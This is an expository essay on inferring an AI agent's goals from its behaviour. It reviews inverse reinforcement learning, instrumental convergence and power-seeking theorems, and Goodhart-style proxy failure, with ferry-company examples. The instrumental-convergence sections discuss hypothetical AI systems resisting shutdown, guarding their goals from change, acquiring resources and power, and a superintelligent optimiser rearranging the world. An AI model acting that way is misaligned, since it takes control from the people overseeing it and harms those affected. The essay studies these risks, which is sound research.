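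In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and choose a shortest path that passes through y. Moving the walls shows that y does attract it. In another arrangement, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which gives the observer an idea of the relative value of the two squares.

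An experimenter with complete control over the environment can do much better. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, keeping the winners until only the best state is left, and finds the worst state in the same way. For each other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the certain state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one environment can contain many of these choices, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For a thousand states, about thirty experiments would determine every reward to within 1% of the scale.

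Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares with rewards of up to 10. For the best method that used only one maze, the largest error on any square's reward still averaged more than 5. Observers of a ferry company can't change its environment at all, so they have to wait for an event such as a storm or a rival's offer to see how it behaves under different conditions.

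Amin and Singh's result assumes that reward depends only on the state the agent is in. The second reward function for cash and goods breaks this assumption, because it gives 8.1 for arriving at cash and −0.9 for staying there. An observer who accepts the assumption can rule that function out immediately, but without any evidence from the agent's behaviour. An observer who allows reward to depend on the step taken cannot rule out either function, however many new mazes and shops the agent is observed in.

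Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a way to narrow down the rewards that could explain an agent's behaviour. They studied agents that get a bonus for randomness and so try every action now and then, but take better ones more often. An observer can infer how much better such an agent considers one action than another from how often it picks each. This is more than an observer can learn from an agent that always takes the best action.

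Even so, one environment isn't enough. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 3 independent numbers for each state, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. That makes 30, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom. Cao and colleagues proved that these correspond exactly to the *value* of each state, the total the agent expects to collect from there onwards. The observer can assign any values to the states, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy. This freedom exists because an agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and its choice doesn't show how much each contributed.

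If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in worlds with different dynamics, observing both is usually enough to identify that function up to an added constant. The two problems must be *value-distinguishing*, which roughly means that no change in the values assigned to states in one problem can be exactly offset by a change in the other. This usually holds if different actions lead to sufficiently different states. But if the two problems are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the agents' policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

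Changing the agent's discount factor can make the two reward functions for cash and goods produce different behaviour. Suppose the agent can either earn cash or take a prize worth 6 that ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, it turns down the prize under both reward functions, because earning and spending cash is worth 9. With a discount factor of 0.5, earning and spending cash is worth only 5 under the first function, so the agent takes the prize. Under the second, it is worth 8.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.6, so the agent earns the cash. The choices differ because the shaping term was defined with a discount factor of 0.9 and cancels out only for an agent with that discount factor.

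A deadline can help an observer tell two reward functions apart, because functions that produce the same behaviour in an agent with unlimited time can produce different behaviour when time is short. Cao and colleagues also prove results for agents with a limited number of steps, provided the reward rule stays the same throughout, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the agent's actions are varied enough. Suppose our agent is in its starting state with one step left. Cash it can't spend is worthless under the first reward but still brings 8.1 under the second.

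All this depends on the reward being the same in both observations. An analyst might compare a year when the ferry company was close to bankruptcy, and its managers could plan little further than the next loan payment, with a comfortable year. If the owners replaced the managers in between, the analyst may be comparing two objectives.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues consider what an observer will use the reward for. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the observer's question. For example, suppose an engineer infers a reward from an expert's behaviour to train a robot for the same job in the same place. Either of the two rewards for cash and goods would do, because both produce the same best policy.

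Not knowing a system's objective becomes dangerous when circumstances change, because objectives that led to the same behaviour may then lead to different behaviour. Suppose a ferry company sails on doubtful mornings, when the boat gets across half the time and turns back half the time. The company may want to cross, and value a crossing at 10 and turning back at 0. It may want to turn back, and value a crossing at 0 and turning back at 10. Or it may just like going out, and value both at 5. Sailing is worth 5 on average in all three cases, so if staying in port is worth 4, the company sails. Then it buys a better boat that gets across nine times in ten. Sailing is now worth 9 to a company that wants to cross, 5 to one that just likes going out, and 1 to one that wants to turn back. The first two would still sail, but the third would stay in port.

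Skalse and colleagues use the term *redistribution* for changes of this sort, which move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. They prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes, a reward function can fit all the behaviour in the old environment and still take any average values in the new one, wherever the two environments' dynamics differ. An observer can avoid this by assuming that outcomes don't affect the reward directly, but then has to defend the assumption.

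Asking an agent to compare options can reveal more than watching it act. If an agent repeatedly compares pairs of short pieces of behaviour, and makes mistakes more often when the two are close in value, its answers determine the reward for every possible step. In the cash example, it would compare earning cash and stopping there with doing nothing. Under the first reward it would pick each half the time, and under the second it would nearly always pick the cash. An agent that made no mistakes would reveal less, because its answers would show which piece was better but not by how much. This result holds only if the errors follow a particular formula and the agent answers sincerely.

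### An agent of unknown competence

All these results assume that the agent chooses well, or makes kinds of errors that the observer knows about. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. The observer has to infer both R and p from the policy, p(R), alone. The paper generously assumes that the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

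Behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's objective, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Suppose an agent earns cash and buys goods. It may want goods and plan well, or it may hate goods and always choose the action that serves its own wishes worst. It may also want nothing and act from fixed habit, or want at each moment to do exactly what it is doing. Opening another shop, changing the discount factor or setting a deadline can't distinguish the first two cases, because reversing both what the agent wants and how it plans leaves its behaviour the same in every situation.

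Choosing the wrong reward could have serious practical consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does on the agent's behalf, at least one reward fits everything the agent did but makes the helper's actions a poor choice. Judged by that reward, the helper falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible helper would.

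Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not reveal what the agent really wants. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A computer can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pair "no wants, fixed habits" adds only a line or two to that program, so this empty explanation is about as simple as an explanation can be. The mirror image of the true pair may seem absurdly contrived, but it adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish the agent's real wishes from their opposite.

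They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the empty one. Such an account has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and behaviour alone doesn't show which is which. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and change their minds when someone rewords the question.

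This last part is a conjecture with supporting arguments, and the formal results also have a loophole. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express a minus sign briefly. That seems right to me for ordinary programming languages, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

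The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, notes that if two theories make the same predictions, either will do for predicting. But someone who wants to help the agent needs to know whether to bring it goods or take them away. Real observers also see only part of a policy, and they guess the rest from how competent they think the agent is. Suppose an agent in an open shop doesn't spend its cash. It may want cash, in which case buying would reduce its reward by 10. Or it may want goods but not have learned how to buy them, in which case teaching it would change its behaviour.

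People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. Dennett's intentional stance starts with one, since the observer predicts that a system will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and goals.

Researchers have tried to make such assumptions more realistic. The simplest model treats errors as random slips that are rarer when they have worse consequences, so it fails when people keep making the same mistake. Suppose the boiler operator means to call the mechanic about the jammed needle but puts it off every day. After a month, an observer who expects only random slips will conclude that the operator doesn't want the gauge repaired, but one who knows about procrastination will look for other signs,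 such as whether the operator would let a colleague book the visit for next week.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts of this kind. Evans and colleagues modelled agents that, like the operator, give too much weight to the present. Singh and colleagues allowed for different attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data but ran into serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of human error can lead to large mistakes about the reward, but these shrink as the model improves.

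That last finding is encouraging because it means a model of error can be useful without being perfect. But Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever be perfectly accurate, and each one relies on knowledge from outside the behaviour it explains. Psychologists have studied human procrastination for decades, but nobody has a comparable record for a new kind of AI system, whose mistakes may not resemble ours.

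### Known goals, unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even an observer who knows an agent's objective, and knows that it plans perfectly, may be unable to predict its behaviour in a new setting, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's world model.

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose objective is for as many patients as possible to recover. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Two types have healthy blood pressure, and A works for one of them while B works for both. The other three have poor blood pressure, and each treatment works for one of them. So A helps two patients in five and B helps three in five. The AI has learned all these rates correctly, which the researchers call being *grounded*, and it prescribes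 B.

The hospital then gives every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for the two types whose blood pressure was already healthy. But nobody has seen how the other three types respond to A or B when their blood pressure is healthy, so the AI's experience is compatible with very different beliefs about how they will respond.

| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
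|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| After it, according to one world model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| After it, according to another | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Both world models match everything the AI has done and seen. An AI with the first model will keep prescribing B, while an AI with the second will switch to A. An observer who saw the switch might suspect that the AI was no longer pursuing recovery, even though its objective was the same and the switch came from beliefs that the old data never tested.

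Observers can rule an action out if its best possible result in the new situation is worse than another action's worst possible result. Treatment B is sure to help the two types it already helped, so its worst case is 2 in 5. Treatment A is sure to help one type and might help all three of the untested ones, so its best case is 4 in 5. B might therefore be worse than A by 0.4. But A's worst case is 1 in 5 and B's best case is 5 in 5, so A might also be worse than B by 0.8, and observers can't rule out either treatment.

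In general, when the AI has no further information about the individual patient, an observer can rule out treatment A if and only if

P_B(recovery and healthy pressure) > P_A(recovery and healthy pressure) + P_A(poor pressure),

where P_B and P_A are the probabilities seen under each treatment before the change. Suppose nine patients in ten had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and that B worked for all of these and A for half. Then the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the AI will not choose A. What helps is that the new situation was already common in the old data. Where the inequality fails, Bellot and colleagues prove that there are always two world models that fit the data and recommend different treatments.

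Seeing the AI in more environments tightens these limits, but they disappear if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what. In that case no record of past behaviour, however long, rules out any decision. Some beliefs stay hidden even in familiar settings. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, in the sense that a patient would have done better or worse as a member of another group.

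The paper then drops the assumption that the observer knows the objective. Suppose the hospital measures recovery with a blood test, while the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with a good test result at least 90% of the time. The possible shortfall rises from 0.8 to 0.82 for A and from 0.4 to 0.64 for B. If the observer cannot assume any connection between the test and what the AI pursues, both rise to 1, the maximum, and the observer can infer nothing about the AI's next choice from its past ones. To infer more, an observer must know something beforehand about the agent's goals, beliefs or competence. Researchers can arrange this by training a model to pursue an objective they chose.

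## Why seeking money, power or resources says little about final goals

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can often guess some of what it will want, because a few things help with almost any goal. Someone who saves money may be planning a wedding, a lawsuit or an early retirement. The money is then an *instrumental goal*, which a person wants because it helps them get something else, while the wedding may be a *final goal*, which they want for itself.

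The idea that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones is called *instrumental convergence*. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from interference, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired the idea with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, we may be able to predict what a very capable system will acquire without knowing its final goal.

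*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal essay by the AI researcher Alexander Turner, compares three imaginary AI systems whose respective goals are to make paperclips, to produce blue pixels on a webcam and to make people look happy. All three have reason to resist being shut down, to gain computing power and to stop anyone from changing their goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned from goals to behaviour, and their conclusion makes it hard to reason from behaviour back to goals. If three systems with different goals would all buy computers, seeing one of them buy computers doesn't show which goal it has.

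### How far a pile of cash shifts the odds

Suppose an observer thinks the ferry company has one of three final goals, all equally likely: to own as much money as possible, to keep the island connected, or to control the crossing. A company with any of these goals would probably build up cash. With the first goal, it wants the cash itself. With the second, it needs a reserve in case an engine fails, and with the third, it needs enough to outlast rivals in a price war.

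By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action).

Suppose the three goals are equally likely at first, and the chance of hoarding cash is 92% for a company that wants money, 88% for one that wants to serve the island and 90% for one that wants control. The overall chance of hoarding is then 90%, so seeing the company hoard cash raises the probability that it wants money only from 33% to 34% (0.92 × (1/3) / 0.90).

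Then a rival offers to buy the company for far more than the route could ever earn, and the company refuses.

| Final goal | Chance of hoarding cash | Probability after hoarding | Chance of refusing the offer | Probability after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 92% | 34% | 10% | 7% |
| Connecting the island | 88% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Control of the crossing | 90% | 33% | 90% | 60% |

The company's refusal to sell multiplies by nine the odds that it wants control rather than money. The refusal hardly changes the probability that the company wants to serve the island, because a company with that goal might sell or refuse, depending on what it expected the buyer to do about winter sailings.

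More years of hoarding would add little evidence about whether the final goal is money or service. Even if each year were independent evidence, ten years would raise the odds of money against service only from even to about 1.6 to 1. The actual shift would be smaller, because a reserve that made sense last year usually makes sense this year too.

Hoarding is still evidence against some goals. If the owners wanted to take out as much as possible this year, there might be only a 10% chance that they would leave cash in the company, so finding cash there would count heavily against that explanation. Retained cash suggests that the company has plans for the future, but it doesn't show what those plans are.

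### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of instrumental convergence. They considered worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in and follows the best possible policy for its reward function. They measured the power of a state s by how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions R:

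POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into a weighted average per step.

Turner's essay illustrates this with a game in which an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Whichever it gets lasts forever. The reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has taken candy gets 1/2 per step on average, while one that has waited can pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, waiting is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best and two of them require waiting.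 Having cash is like waiting, since its owner can still choose what to buy.

The theorems don't require random rewards of this kind. Suppose candy is worth 10, chocolate 5 and a hug 1, and consider all six ways of assigning those numbers to the three endings. Candy gets the 10 in two of them, so a far-sighted agent should wait in the other four. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting arrangements like these. If the futures one action opens up include a copy of those another opens up, and the agent can't reach either set in some other way, then at least as many arrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

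A similar result about shutdown holds for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that stays active can still reach many possible endings. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying active. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

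These conditions matter, as another example in Turner's essay shows. In a small world with one-way paths, going straight to a dead end has about a 91% chance of being the best choice under one distribution of rewards.

### Do the theorems apply to real systems?

Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable, that trained systems rarely find the best policy, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

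By May 2023, Turner had become much more critical of the essay. He added a note calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. A system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, so a theorem about the best policies for that reward may not describe the system that training produces.

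In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli tried to close part of this gap by dropping the assumptions that the agent sees everything and acts optimally. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn. Their account depends on whether a system is *retargetable*, meaning that someone can redirect its choices by changing a setting such as its goal.

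In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting reward functions at all. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the original theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI systems safe, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but if it is right, we can't conclude much from a designer's choice to model shutdown as a single state.

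Thorstad also doubts that we can learn what an agent is likely to value by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we also list blackmail, murder and many other crimes he could commit, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

This is a strong objection to using the theorems to forecast what AI systems will do. It weakens the argument about evidence much less, because the observer of the ferry company only needs to judge how likely each of the three serious candidate goals is to lead to hoarding, not count every possible goal.

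### The price and kind of power

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

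An agent's goals are easier to infer when it gives up a lot to gain resources. If an island's ferry company saves its spare cash, that reveals little about its goals. But if it cancels engine repairs to save more, serving the island is probably not its main goal, because a company that wanted the money for that purpose would have spent it on the engines.

Gallow also tested instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. If he is right, resource-seeking is a little more informative than Omohundro's argument suggests, but only for an observer who starts with no idea what the agent wants.

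Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, as more money or energy might, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it. But real options usually widen the range in some directions and narrow it in others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking of every option by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

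His proof uses two kinds of power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The first kind lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should choose the first, because the second leaves a 1/5 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance of success instead of 1/2.

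The kind of power an agent seeks can be evidence about its goals, even when seeking power in itself is not. For example, a ferry company that spends its reserves on insurance and spare engines behaves as if there is some outcome it wants to avoid, while one that risks everything on a bid for the only pier behaves as if it wants one particular outcome.

### Tests that separate money from what it buys

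An agent that wants money only for what it buys should lose interest in money once it can buy nothing more that the agent wants. Suppose the harbour board pays the ferry company partly in vouchers for repairs at a particular yard, and the yard closes for good. A company that wanted the repairs will stop accepting vouchers, while one that has come to want the vouchers themselves will keep collecting them. Ordinary money rarely becomes this useless, though Turner's essay points out that banknotes would be little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. A rich person who keeps earning after buying everything they want is a closer case, but they may be saving for their children or against a disaster, or may enjoy the status that wealth brings.

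We can also test what an agent wants by watching what it does near the end of its *horizon*, the period it plans for. Suppose the ferry company must close in three years, when its licence expires. If it wants to serve the island, it should spend its reserve on extra sailings before then, but if it wants money for its own sake, it should keep adding to the reserve until the last day. This test is weaker when the deadline is uncertain, since an elderly person who doesn't know how long they will live has good reason to keep some savings. But it is surprising for an agent with a short task to hoard. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only delay the delivery, so if the agent started gathering them, we should suspect that it had some other goal.

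An agent may also have to choose between money and control. The offer for the ferry company forced this choice, and researchers have studied founders and managers who gave up money to stay in charge. Refusing to sell is evidence against money as the final goal, but control can also be a means. The company may want to keep control because it doesn't trust anyone else to sail in February. The buyer could test this by adding a binding promise to sail all year, with a large penalty for breaking it. That promise would give a company that wanted control only for the islanders' sake much less reason to refuse, but it wouldn't change the answer of one that wanted control for its own sake.

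The last test is whether the company will raise its reported profit when there is no real gain. Suppose it bought its boats for £6 million and spreads the cost over ten years, which reduces reported profit by £600,000 a year. Spreading the cost over twenty years instead would raise reported profit by £300,000 a year, but the boats would be no better and, leaving tax aside, the company would have no more cash. A company that wants a higher profit figure would pay an accountant £10,000 to make this change for its own sake, but one that wants wealth wouldn't.

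This case is like the jammed needle, except that a false profit figure can bring real benefits, such as a bank loan or a bonus for the managers. The test is therefore clearer when nobody outside the company will see the figure. An agent that uses a figure to guide its decisions also has a reason to keep it accurate, and Omohundro expected almost all advanced AI systems to guard against corruption of the systems that measure their success.

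### How a means can become an end

These tests can give different results for the same agent at different times, because something that starts as a means may turn into an end, possibly through habit. Suppose the ferry company's founder nearly went bankrupt in the early years and checked the bank balance every evening. Thirty years later the company could survive ten bad winters, but the founder still checks the balance and turns down every expense. If this is only a habit, the founder might relax once somebody explains how large the reserve is, but if the balance has become a final goal, the founder will still look for new ways to raise it.

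Selection can have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. If the company promotes whichever managers save the most, it may end up with senior managers who enjoy saving, even though the owners only wanted a reserve. Similarly, according to the essay *Non superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*, a desire to spread one's genes may be too unlikely to arise through mutation, so organisms more often end up wanting things that stand in for it. The essay also gives profit as an example of a goal that human institutions reward people for pursuing. Training can have this effect on AI systems too. Thorstad mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to collect keys for their own sake.

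Selection between companies can make profit look like a shared aim when it is only a condition of survival. In a hypothetical group of a hundred ferry companies, twenty aim to make a profit and eighty aim to serve their islands. In a hard decade, every company that can't cover its costs closes, leaving fifteen of the profit-seeking companies and thirty of the others. All forty-five survivors are profitable, so an observer who concluded that they were in business for profit would be wrong about two-thirds of them.

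Companies that need profit only to survive behave differently from those that want it for its own sake once they have enough money. After paying its lenders and filling its reserve, the first kind can afford to run a loss-making boat in February, while the second will cancel the sailing. If competition is so fierce that no company ever has money to spare, both will cancel it, and nobody will be able to tell from their accounts which company had which goal.

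## When pursuing a measure damages the goal it stands for

A company or an AI system can pursue a proxy for years without doing harm, because progress on the proxy usually comes with progress on the underlying goal. The harm starts when further gains in the proxy begin to set back the goal. Neth calls this *proxy failure*, a term taken from John and colleagues.

### How a proxy and its goal come apart

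Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a score reflects both the goal and some random error, then choosing the highest score also means choosing a lucky error. Suppose the ferry company gives skippers a one-month trial and hires whoever saves the most fuel. The saving depends on the skipper's skill and on the weather. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

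expected skill = score × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(weather)).

Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 20 litres a day and weather one of 10, giving variances of 400 and 100. A skipper who beat the average by 50 litres then has an expected skill of 50 × 400/500 = 40 litres above average. Under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected skill, so choosing the top scorer is never harmful, though that skipper will probably be less skilled than the trial suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

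The bell curve matters here because the result depends on how common very large errors are, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. We can see why if we ignore the weather and suppose instead that one fuel meter in a thousand is broken and shows a saving of 1,000 litres, whoever is driving.

| Skippers tried | Chance that at least one has a broken meter | Expected skill of the one hired |
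|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 30 litres above average |
| 100 | 10% | 45 litres above average |
| 1,000 | 63% | 24 litres above average |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | average |

Trying more skippers helps at first, but past a certain point the company mostly finds skippers whose meters are broken. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, where choosing the highest score remains useful because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors.

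*Extremal* failure happens when someone pushes a proxy outside the range in which people had checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Similarly, suppose a boiler gauge is accurate up to 80 and the plant starts paying the operator for high readings. A reading of 90 might then mean a pressure of 110, and ten years of accurate readings around 50 would not have revealed the problem. This error is harder to correct than noise because nobody has data from the range that matters.

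*Causal* failure happens when an action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A company might use an accurate map of wind speeds to choose a valley for its windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong. The boiler operator who bends the gauge's needle is a cruder case.

*Adversarial* failure involves other people with goals of their own. If the ferry company pays its mechanics a bonus for each fault they repair, some may loosen bolts so they can be paid for tightening them. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

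### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out, even when every measurement is accurate and nobody cheats. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), and Neth has since reworked their model.

The model represents the world as a list of *features*, such as how many passengers the ferry company carries, how rested its crews are and how often it sails in February. Each feature has a *lower bound*. A *cost function* determines which combinations of features are feasible, and increasing any feature always raises the function's value. True value rises with every feature, but the proxy rises with only some of them and doesn't depend on the rest. An optimiser moves between feasible combinations until the proxy is as high as possible.

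When the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it ignores is at its lower bound. Suppose the proxy ignores February sailings and the company still runs more of them than the minimum. It could cut a few without changing the proxy, then spend the money saved on something the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum. This holds for any method of optimisation, even though the proxy doesn't penalise February sailings.

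The argument assumes that all the features compete for the same resources, which isn't always true. Rested crews have fewer collisions, so a company that counts only passengers still has a reason to let its crews sleep. The theorem applies to things that only take resources away from raising the proxy, such as running a boat with six passengers on a stormy morning.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and a state is affordable if

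2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so equal amounts of both are best. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a total of about 6.64.

Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The optimiser lets y fall to 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 of the budget, and uses the other 19 on x. It ends at about (4.25, 0), with a total of 4.25. The table shows one route there from (3, 3), in which the optimiser reduces beauty only when it can't raise x otherwise.

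| Happiness | Beauty | Cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser has money to spare, and true value rises. Then it has to give up more and more beauty for each gain in happiness, until it loses two units of beauty to gain the last quarter of a unit of happiness. Someone who started at (3, 3) ends up worse off. Someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, ends up slightly better off, though stopping at (4, 2) would have been much better.

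The damage in this example occurs because each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 10, the optimiser could trade beauty for happiness one for one, and the point that maximises the proxy, (10, 0), would be as good as any other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only two of these. Whichever two they pick, overall value eventually falls below its starting point.

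### How bad is the end point?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, under which an incomplete proxy is sure to do damage. For any level of true value, the states that reach it and stay within the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds, must form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or make the world worse than the chosen level.

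They proved that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, provided some ignored feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, happiness can never go above 4.32, however little beauty there is. The optimiser would end with a total of about −5.7 if beauty could fall to −10, and about −95.7 if it could fall to −100.

One of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak to explain actual cases, because features may not be able to fall far enough to cause an overall loss. The example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) gains from pursuing the proxy, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

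Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes any measure of value that can't fall below some level. Suppose we use an S-shaped curve to convert x + y into a value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, so the proxy still leads to the same bad corner. But every feasible state now has a value above 0, and without the lower bounds these states extend without limit towards less happiness and less beauty, so Compactness fails.

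Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in the best feasible states, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. The optimiser drives every ignored feature to its minimum, so it must miss the best outcome if this condition holds. *Actual Balance* requires that some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If this condition holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

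Actual Balance classifies the two starting points correctly. With no beauty, the total can't exceed 4.25, which is less than the 6 available at (3, 3) but more than the 4 at (2, 2). The condition also requires little of our measure of value, which only has to identify the states that are better than the present one.

The theorem's weakness is that it comes close to assuming its conclusion. If we assume that losing all of some ignored feature would be worse than the status quo, and that the optimiser will remove all of it, little remains to prove. Whether those assumptions hold is a factual question about each proxy, which the islanders could probably answer for February sailings. The theorem also describes only where the optimiser ends up, and an organisation might take a century to get there, if it ever does.

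*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when an AI system's pursuit of a fixed objective would end in catastrophe. The objective scores outcomes and ignores how the system reached them. In the paper's model, nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless, and the present is much better. A robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score of its camera images would rearrange the world to raise that score.

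To prevent this, designers would have to put more information about what they value into the objective than Marklund and colleagues think is practical. But they also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Their theorem doesn't cover designers who keep revising the objective. It also assumes that good outcomes are very rare, which is plausible for arrangements of matter in general but harder to judge for the outcomes a particular system could reach.

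### Measurements on language models

Researchers can observe proxy failure in language models. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model* to predict which answer a person would prefer. They use the reward model's score as a proxy for what people want and train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

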